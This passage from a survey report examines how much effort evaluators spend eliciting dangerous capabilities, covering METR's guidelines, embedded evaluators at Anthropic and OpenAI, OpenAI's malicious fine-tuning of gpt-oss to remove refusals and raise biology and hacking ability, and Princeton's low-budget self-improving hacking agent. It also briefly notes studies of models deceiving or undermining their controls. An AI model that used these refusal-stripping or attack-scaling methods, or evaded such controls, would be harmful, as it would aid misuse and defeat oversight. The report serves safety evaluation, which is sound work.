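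At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they don't expect another team to do much better, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR recommends checking this afterwards by having another team try. But the evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement, even if a team trying a hundred strategies might find one that worked within a week. A developer can easily try a hundred strategies, so the declaration is weaker evidence of what the developer could achieve than of what an attacker with one small team could.

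When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct or respond to further work as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### The $2 million budget

The accompanying protocol budgets less than $2 million and less than a month for each evaluation. METR based these figures on what developers could tolerate, not on any attacker's resources. A month seemed a reasonable time to pause a release or a larger training run, and ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, above which the expense might become significant for the smallest leading developers. The budget is a fixed sum, unlike Anthropic's one per cent of training cost.

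If a team at the developer cannot get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. However, the team might have missed an easy trick, and general progress in building agents could later make such gains possible with less effort.

Evaluators give each task an inference budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that eight hours of expert work cost about $1,000, so by that estimate an eight-hour task would get at least $2,000 of compute. METR conceded that an AI system costing twenty times as much as a person might still be a concern, but found that agents at the time generally made poor use of much larger budgets. It was already interested in comparing what people and models achieve at each level of spending, and in July 2026, METR (2026)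 described a measure of this kind. The measure, called the expenditure horizon, is the amount of spending at which humans and AI make the same progress. Evaluators calculate it from the agent's score at different levels of spending and an estimate of what additional human labour would achieve. It suits cases where the actor is the developer, because a company deciding whether to automate its research will compare the same two costs.

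### What OpenAI's post-training added to GPT-4

In its companion study, METR compared OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4 with its own. To measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training, it tested the raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023, all with the same simple scaffold. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first adopted OpenAI's chat format for calling tools, then added better tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the agent generated eight actions at every step and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

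The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, estimation problems and difficult science questions. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that point.

| Agent | Success rate |
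|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

METR gives the gain from OpenAI's post-training as 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25). That is comparable to the gain from replacing the earlier, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the last two margins of error were independent, the margin on that gain would be about 8 points, so the true gain could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 16 points.

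METR began with a model that already followed instructions and used tools, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI's engineers were three times as good as METR's. METR had also spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, and better prompts might have narrowed the 26-point gap. But METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and left many obvious techniques untried. It tentatively concluded that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once someone has fine-tuned the model competently, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

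The result may not carry over to dangerous tasks. METR had chosen moderately difficult tasks, which show differences between agents well, and few of them had much to do with serious harm. It thought that dangerous abilities might be less similar to those OpenAI had already optimised, leaving more room for easy gains. If a developer mainly improves its models at programming and research, its own post-training is a reasonable yardstick for automated research. A specialist attacker might still add a good deal in a field the developer neglects. The study also predates developers' heavy spending on reinforcement learning, so its figure of 26 points is a poor guide to what post-training adds today.

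### Budgets for a small evaluator

An evaluator who tested only the raw GPT-4 would have reported a 5% success rate for a model that OpenAI soon brought to 30%. Adding a safety margin of 8 points, the size of METR's own improvement, would have raised the estimate only to 13%. A small team therefore gains more from access to the developer's best version than from a larger budget for work on an early one. If the developer is still training the model, the margin also has to allow for further gains from that training.

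One could also set the elicitation budget as a share of what the developer spends on post-training. None of the developers and evaluators discussed so far, including METR, has proposed a number for this share. If a developer spent $500 million on post-training, METR's $2 million would be 0.4% of it. The total METR raised over six months of 2026, about $71 million in commitments for all its work, would be about 14%.

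Spending a larger share of the developer's post-training budget may improve the evaluators' estimate only a little. Suppose a model's score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in post-training spending, and evaluators spend as effectively as the developer does. If they spend a fraction f of what the developer will spend before the next test, their score will fall short of the developer's by s × log₁₀(1/f). The shortfall is 2s at 1% and s at 10%, so the evaluators would pay ten times as much to halve their error. If they knew s, they could spend 1% and add 2s to their score as a safety margin. Real models may not follow this curve, but METR had hoped to find relationships of this sort between performance and elicitation effort.

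A rule based on such a share would also be hard for the public to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot make public for commercial reasons.

A small evaluator can instead check the developer's own elicitation. METR pointed out in its protocol that a developer can get a low score without cheating, because a model trained as a helpful assistant does badly on long autonomous tasks unless someone prepares it for them. It suggested that outsiders could do the whole elicitation themselves or review the developer's report for warning signs. The weakest option was a public statement by the developer that it had tried its best, with whistleblowers as the only check. Under the guidelines, reviewers can read the transcripts of the test runs and confirm that the evaluators handled each failure properly,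 which costs far less than repeating the work.

### Access and time in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that outside assessors including METR and Apollo had received early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates. But METR had relatively little time with o3 and expected that more elicitation would bring higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. This expectation is nearly the opposite of the declaration at the end of METR's guidelines.

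METR has since reviewed more of developers' own work. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. For the second review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In February and March 2026, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the access they gave METR to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

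In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR did not need an elicitation budget close to Anthropic's to reach this judgement.

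METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. This saves METR a large expense but gives developers some influence over how much elicitation METR can afford.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

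Anthropic gave this access to METR first. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

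Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR soon used its access to study AI R&D acceleration, the risk for which the developer matters most. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

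OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and OpenAI has promised it the tools and compute it needs, without naming an amount.

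Critics say this falls well short of what an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, on Boise State Public Radio's website, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

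In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026). According to Chen, evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell how tight the limits are.

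METR's assessment at OpenAI concerns the same kind of training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run and do elicitation experiments within agreed resources. METR will use this access to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Evaluators with the same access could also test each checkpoint for dangerous abilities and plot the scores against what OpenAI had spent by that point. This would give them a measured value of s for that run, and OpenAI would already have paid for the training.

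## OpenAI's simulated attacker with a seven-figure budget

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers simulated an attacker by further training the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then testing the result. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment and specifies the attacker's skills and approximate budget, which most developers leave vague.

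### Why open weights call for this test

Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated the danger by measuring how reliably a model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. For example, human experts score roughly 20% on one of their tests, which consists of long questions about creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scores zero because it refuses to answer, so its score doesn't reflect what it already knows. After malicious fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts, partly because it had learned more and partly because it no longer refused.

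OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss after releasing it, so it had to test for such retraining beforehand. When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues also point to thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

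### The attacker and the budget

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect training data in the dangerous field. They also assume a large computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of additional post-training on gpt-oss itself.

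A seven-figure budget is at least $1 million and just under $10 million at most. RAND's scheme sets the upper limit at $1 million for a crime syndicate and $10 million for a standard state operation, including staff and all other expenses. OpenAI's figure covers only computing, so OpenAI assumed a richer attacker than almost any criminal group.

The budget is also large compared with the cost of the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour costs $2, the run cost $4.2 million, and Anthropic's old rule of one per cent would have allowed an elicitation budget of $42,000. OpenAI's attacker has at least about 24 times that. At the same price, an attacker with $1 million could buy about a quarter of the computing used in the original run, and one with $9 million, near the top of the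 range, could repeat the whole run twice. The main obstacles to building a comparable model would then be expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, and Wallace and colleagues do not report what OpenAI spent on its own fine-tuning, so readers cannot check whether the two matched. OpenAI may have made up for any shortfall with skill, since its researchers used the same reinforcement learning system that the company uses for its reasoning models. They expected further training to bring limited gains, because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. They looked for improvements in specific dangerous skills and did not expect a leap in general ability.

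### What the training added in biology

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and used its highest reasoning setting throughout. They first made a version that almost never refused and was still about as capable in general. For biology, they continued reinforcement learning with a web browser, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raised biology scores. The training data included public and internal sets of biology and chemistry questions, as well as laboratory protocols into which o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model that spring, had inserted errors for the model to find. The researchers added these protocols because, in early experiments, the model fell furthest short of human experts at correcting faulty procedures.

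OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts, with a version of o3 that does not refuse, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
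| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols from experts' own work | 36% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The 80% baseline is more demanding because it is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, while the 36% baseline is the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI reports that all the models beat the 63% that an expert at that percentile scored on the tacit knowledge test.

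SecureBio ran four further tests on dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and had people probe them by hand. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 in that wider assessment and that its answers had less depth.

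The researchers also tried using more inference compute through consensus voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and its most common answer is taken as final. On the tacit knowledge test, more votes did not improve the score. Voting requires no judgement from the user, so it would suit an attacker who cannot tell a good protocol from a bad one, but it corrects only occasional mistakes. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting will select that mistake however many votes are added, so an attacker could spend a great deal on this method without getting better answers.

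OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a capability threshold called "High". A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Because the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored lower than o3, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below High.

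That reasoning depends on the judgement about o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the experiment, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines in all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The gap between o3 and the threshold may therefore have been small, and it depended heavily on one skill, correcting faulty protocols. An attacker with better data on that skill might have closed it.

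### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from open models already available. It found that on most of the biology tests, at least one of those models matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss when neither had a browser. A 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the net new harm from releasing the model "is limited".

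The researchers did not give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning, and in OpenAI's own tests those models had no browser. To estimate what a browser might add, the researchers tested a research tool from the AI search company Perplexity that appears to be built on DeepSeek R1. With equal treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, narrowing gpt-oss's lead. The unequal treatment therefore makes OpenAI's conclusion about added risk more cautious. But the experiment did not measure how dangerous the same attacker could make the rivals, which anyone could already download.

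A comparison with existing models can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report a small added risk until one crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

### Why hacking improved so little

For cybersecurity, the researchers gave the model a command line and a web browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to carry out an operation from start to finish.

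Training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it 3 percentage points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed an operation in any of the five networks. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for these tests, but they expected a professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

OpenAI explains the small gain in hacking by comparing it with the larger gain in biology, which came mostly from ending refusals and from browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Browsing contributed very little, because even after training the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems, such as misjudging time limits, making mistakes with tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained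 the model extensively to work as an agent, so more practice on hacking challenges did little to correct these problems. The result fits METR's earlier work on GPT-4, which added little to the model's performance after OpenAI's own post-training.

The researchers tried several other methods, including training the model to imitate successful attempts and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points. Repeated attempts looked more promising. The researchers fitted their results to the formula

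pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α measures how much each new attempt differs from the previous ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the ordinary one for pass@k. If α is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and extra attempts are worth less. For example, with p at 2%, an attacker needs about 69 independent attempts for a 75% chance of success, but about 4,700 if α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

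Whether an attacker can use 367 attempts depends on the operation as well as the money. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities can run them all on a private computer, but someone breaking into a live network risks discovery with every failed attempt. That risk limits how many attempts the intruder can make, and a budget in GPU hours does not account for it.

Wallace and colleagues think they may have underestimated the model's ability, because their training data contained no real vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's makers and their scaffolds were simple. The hacking results are therefore better evidence about a rich group that trains on public material than about a state with its own collection of vulnerabilities.

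### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine the method before the release. METR received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR reports that OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, but that its conclusions did not change.

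METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Three of these directly concerned the attacker or the elicitation. METR wanted OpenAI to train the model on data more like ProtocolQA, plot how scores changed with more inference compute, and state what computing, expertise and data it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. The other three were to check that the ProtocolQA results were sound, separate refusals from real failures, and explain what makes a model High. The ProtocolQA check was worthwhile because an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to rerun every model.

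METR counts the request about low-resource actors as implemented, citing the paper's description of the attacker. But an attacker with strong infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing has low resources only compared with OpenAI. The paper does not describe a poorer attacker, and OpenAI left cost estimates for later. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of what someone could do to gpt-oss for $10,000, a sum far more people could raise.

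When asked to explain the High threshold, OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the fine-tuned model's scores but not the score that would have stopped the release.

OpenAI and METR also count the accepted recommendations differently. OpenAI states that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. METR takes this to mean that OpenAI incorporated 9 of METR's 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8. These totals cannot all have been counted the same way, because if METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and 6 of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers would have made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones.

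By METR's count, OpenAI accepted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. It declined a recommendation to have the model produce several answers in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected little further benefit.

### The eliciting actor and the using actor

The High threshold in biology is about novices, but no novice could have carried out OpenAI's fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they see the fine-tuning as a way to estimate the upper limit of the risk from novices. Their test therefore combines an eliciting actor, who improves the model, with a using actor, who tries to cause harm with it.

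In hacking, the person who fine-tunes a model may well be the person who uses it. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in that field to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations, and such attackers could do their own fine-tuning. In biology, however, a skilled team might improve a model and publish it, and a novice might then download it.

This possibility is central to the account of open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can do light fine-tuning on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model; and well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing are comparable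 to those of a model developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one group, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users.

Fine-tuning is expensive, but it only has to be done once. If a team spends $5 million improving gpt-oss-120b and publishes the result, a thousand people can use it without sharing the cost. They need hardware, but the model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. By contrast, Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run, which limits misuse mainly to well-resourced people.

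This changes the third step of the matching argument, in which evaluators estimate what each attacker could spend. A novice with budget b can achieve at most S(b) with a closed model, but with an open model the novice can achieve at least what the best published derivative can do, whoever paid for it. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the budget of the richest actor who might plausibly publish an improved version, and that actor may not be an attacker.

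METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrained gpt-oss and released the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it. A start-up could have more money than a criminal group, hire biologists openly and own valuable data. It would also have a commercial reason to improve the model. OpenAI's experiment covers such actors only up to its assumed budget. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiment, observe that dangerous abilities could emerge as a by-product of fine-tuning for harmless purposes such as general science.

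The start-up might not have to test its version for danger either. The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

The experiment is also weak evidence about a sophisticated team that keeps the improved model for itself. A group with several million dollars to spend on computing could probably afford to hire a trained biologist, so it would start much closer to a weapon than a novice would. A model that falls short of what novices need might still save such a group months of work, but OpenAI did not compare the fine-tuned model with a threshold for experts. The experiment best fits a case between these two, in which a capable team with less than $10 million publishes an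 improved model and novices use it.

### Open-weight releases after gpt-oss

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a pre-release adversarial fine-tuning test. They found that the technical reports for most other leading open models did not cover deliberate modification. They worry that developers may be rewarded for superficial safeguards that do well in standard tests but fail once someone retrains the model.

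Their finding does not cover models released later in 2026, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues present as an example of a careful release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not mention a malicious fine-tuning test or an attacker's budget in this account. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. But unless someone retrains the model during that time, the partners learn little about what an attacker could turn it into.

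The same framework's general advice is more demanding. Tse and colleagues consider capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, meaning one with money and computing comparable to a developer's. OpenAI's simulated attacker had fewer resources and could not have built gpt-oss. Few open-weight developers could simulate the better-resourced attacker without spending a large part of what the model cost.

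OpenAI's approach would also be difficult to apply to the many modified models that people publish after a release. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning thousands of models to test them would be hard because it takes so much computing power, and that testers would also have to choose among many learning rates, training methods and datasets. But they also note that some attacks on safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Evaluators can afford to repeat tests on that scale, and researchers at Princeton have simulated an attacker limited to eight GPU hours.

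## Princeton's simulated attacker with eight GPU hours

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with less than $36 for computing, enough to rent one H100 chip for eight hours. OpenAI's simulated attacker, three months later, had at least $1 million. The Princeton attacker starts with a model that anyone can download and has no outside help, including from experts or stronger models. Its only feedback is whether an attempt has worked. Even so, the hacking agent's success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

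### The model and the tasks

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges taken from PicoCTF, a competition for high school students. The researchers removed ten broken challenges, most of which depended on servers that no longer ran. They split the other 90 into 54 development tasks for the attacker to practise on and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty.

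In each round of an attempt, the agent can run a command and read the output. With up to 20 rounds, it solved 58% of the test tasks on average in a single attempt. A 40% relative gain raises that by about 23 percentage points, to about 81%.

The $36 covers only chip rental for all 36 test tasks, about $1 per task. Someone also has to set up the agent and write the scripts that improve it, which a novice might find harder than paying for the chip. Wei and colleagues argue that their methods could still help less sophisticated attackers, because the model improves itself and the attacker needs no expert knowledge of hacking.

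### Five ways to spend eight hours

An attacker can spend computing before an attack, by improving the model or its scaffold on practice tasks, or during the attack, by giving the agent more chances to succeed. The study covers five methods:

| Method | How it works | When the attacker pays | What eight GPU hours buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Run the same agent again from the start | During the attack | Up to 33 attempts |
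| Longer attempts | Allow more rounds per attempt | During the attack | Five attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model reads the transcript and writes advice for the next attempt | During the attack | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Fine-tune the model on its own successful transcripts | Mostly before | Training and up to three attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the steps the agent follows, and the attacker keeps the best design | Mostly before | A few redesigns and up to three attempts |

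Preparation used most of the eight GPU hours. For self-training, it took 1.7 hours to collect 33 successful transcripts and 4.3 to fine-tune the model on them. But the attacker only has to do this once and could then use the improved model on every later target. The same six hours would take less than 3% of a $1,000 budget, RAND's limit for an amateur. Preparation might therefore be a much better use of money for a slightly richer attacker.

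The best method also depends on whether the attacker can reset the target after a failure. That is easy with a private copy of a program, but Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker on a live system gets only one chance. Repeated attempts and prompt refinement are useless in that case because both rely on failing and starting again.

With only one chance, the gains were much smaller. After two redesigns of the workflow, the average number of failures fell from about 16 of the 36 test tasks to 13, and nine redesigns did not lower it further. Extending attempts beyond 40 rounds did not help, partly because the agent tended to get stuck. In one transcript with a limit of 60 rounds, it repeated the same output from the fifth round to the end. The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model outperformed the original on the test tasks, but their breakdown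 of failures shows that it failed 16.8 tasks per attempt, compared with 16.2 for the original.

### How repeated attempts add up

The gain of more than 40% compares one attempt by the original agent with the combined result of many attempts, so it applies only when the attacker can keep starting again.

The pass@k formula shows that an attacker who can recognise a success and has a 5% chance per attempt has about a 40% chance over ten attempts, as long as the attempts are independent. Prompt refinement makes attempts depend on each other, since each one uses advice from the last, so Wei and colleagues instead count the tasks that the agent solves within k attempts. They found that prompt refinement gave the largest gain for the money, but most of that gain seems to come from trying again. An average of 6.7 of the 36 test tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts with refinement, compared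 with 7.0 after ten plain repetitions. Both correspond to a success rate of about 81%, and a difference of 0.3 tasks is too small to show that the advice helped.

Evaluators also have to calculate pass@k for each task separately and then take the average. If every test task had the same 58% chance of success, ten attempts at each would solve more than 99.9% of them. The agent reached only 81% because it nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of all its attempts at a set of ten tasks. With ten attempts at each task, it will solve about four if every task has a 5% chance of success, but only one if one task has a 50% chance and the other nine are impossible.

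With a limited number of runs, evaluators don't know p for any task. Wei and colleagues, who by default ran the agent 12 times on each task, used a standard estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain no success. With one success in 12 runs, half of all groups of six include it, so the estimate of pass@6 is 50%. Putting p = 1/12 into the ordinary formula would give 41%.

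### Testing until scores level off

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and that they publish evidence that they did so. Not all published evaluations of hacking ability meet this standard.

Raising spending until scores level off can save evaluators from estimating an attacker's budget. If scores level off at $100, an attacker with $1,000 gains nothing by spending the rest on the same method. But a different method may still raise the scores. In the Princeton study, continuing a single attempt past 40 rounds did not help, but starting again helped a great deal.

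Scores may also still be rising when evaluators run out of resources for testing. Going from five plain attempts to ten reduced the average number of unsolved tasks from 8.9 to 7.0, a gain of five percentage points, so the benefit of repetition had clearly not levelled off. If each doubling keeps adding a few points, evaluators will need an estimate of the attacker's budget to decide where to stop.

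### How far the result extends

The 40% figure is specific to this model and these tasks. Evaluators can't use it as a standard correction for under-elicitation, because an agent that already solves more than 71% of a set of tasks cannot improve by 40%. The study used one fairly small model, and its results date from early 2025.

The tasks were also easy by the standards of the field. On two harder sets of challenges, the same agent failed about 37 of 40 tasks (Cybench) and about 194 of 200 (NYU CTF) in a single attempt. Raising the number of rounds from 10 to 30 hardly changed this. On NYU CTF, the agent ran out of rounds less often but produced more output in the wrong format, and average failures fell only from 194.9 to 193.2.

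Each of the 36 test tasks is worth nearly three percentage points. The study's error margins reflect differences between runs of the same tasks but leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If the 36 were a random sample of similar challenges, a score of 81% would have a margin of about 13 points either way.

On the other hand, real attackers could do things that the simulated one didn't. Wei and colleagues mention giving the agent a web browser, having a person read the failures and adjust the instructions, and using reinforcement learning instead of simple fine-tuning. For attackers who can reset the target, the experiment is good evidence that a single-attempt score can be badly wrong even at $1 per task, but weak evidence about how wrong it would be for a current model or a harder target.

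### From $36 to $1 million

Eight hours on an H100 cost $36, or $4.50 an hour. The table applies that price to RAND's spending limits, as if the attackers spent everything on computing.

| Attacker | Budget | GPU hours | Multiple of the Princeton budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's simulated attacker | $36 | 8 | 1 |
| Amateur | $1,000 | 222 | 28 |
| Individual professional | $10,000 | 2,222 | 278 |
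| Crime syndicate | $1 million | 222,000 | 28,000 |

OpenAI's simulated attacker starts at the bottom row of the table. Prices vary between providers, but at $2 an hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 GPU hours. Whatever the price, Princeton's budget of eight GPU hours is far below what even an amateur could spend. The two experiments' budgets are very far apart, and interpolating between their results would be a mistake because they used different models and tasks. The gains also depended on the starting point. Most of Princeton's came from allowing more attempts, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning hardly improved a model that had already been trained extensively as an agent.

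### Reporting risk at every budget

Evaluators can measure how risk grows with an attacker's spending and publish the whole curve, rather than settle on one attacker. Readers can then look up any budget they consider plausible. Wei and colleagues did this on a small scale by plotting each method's score against GPU hours, so readers can see which method works best at a given budget.

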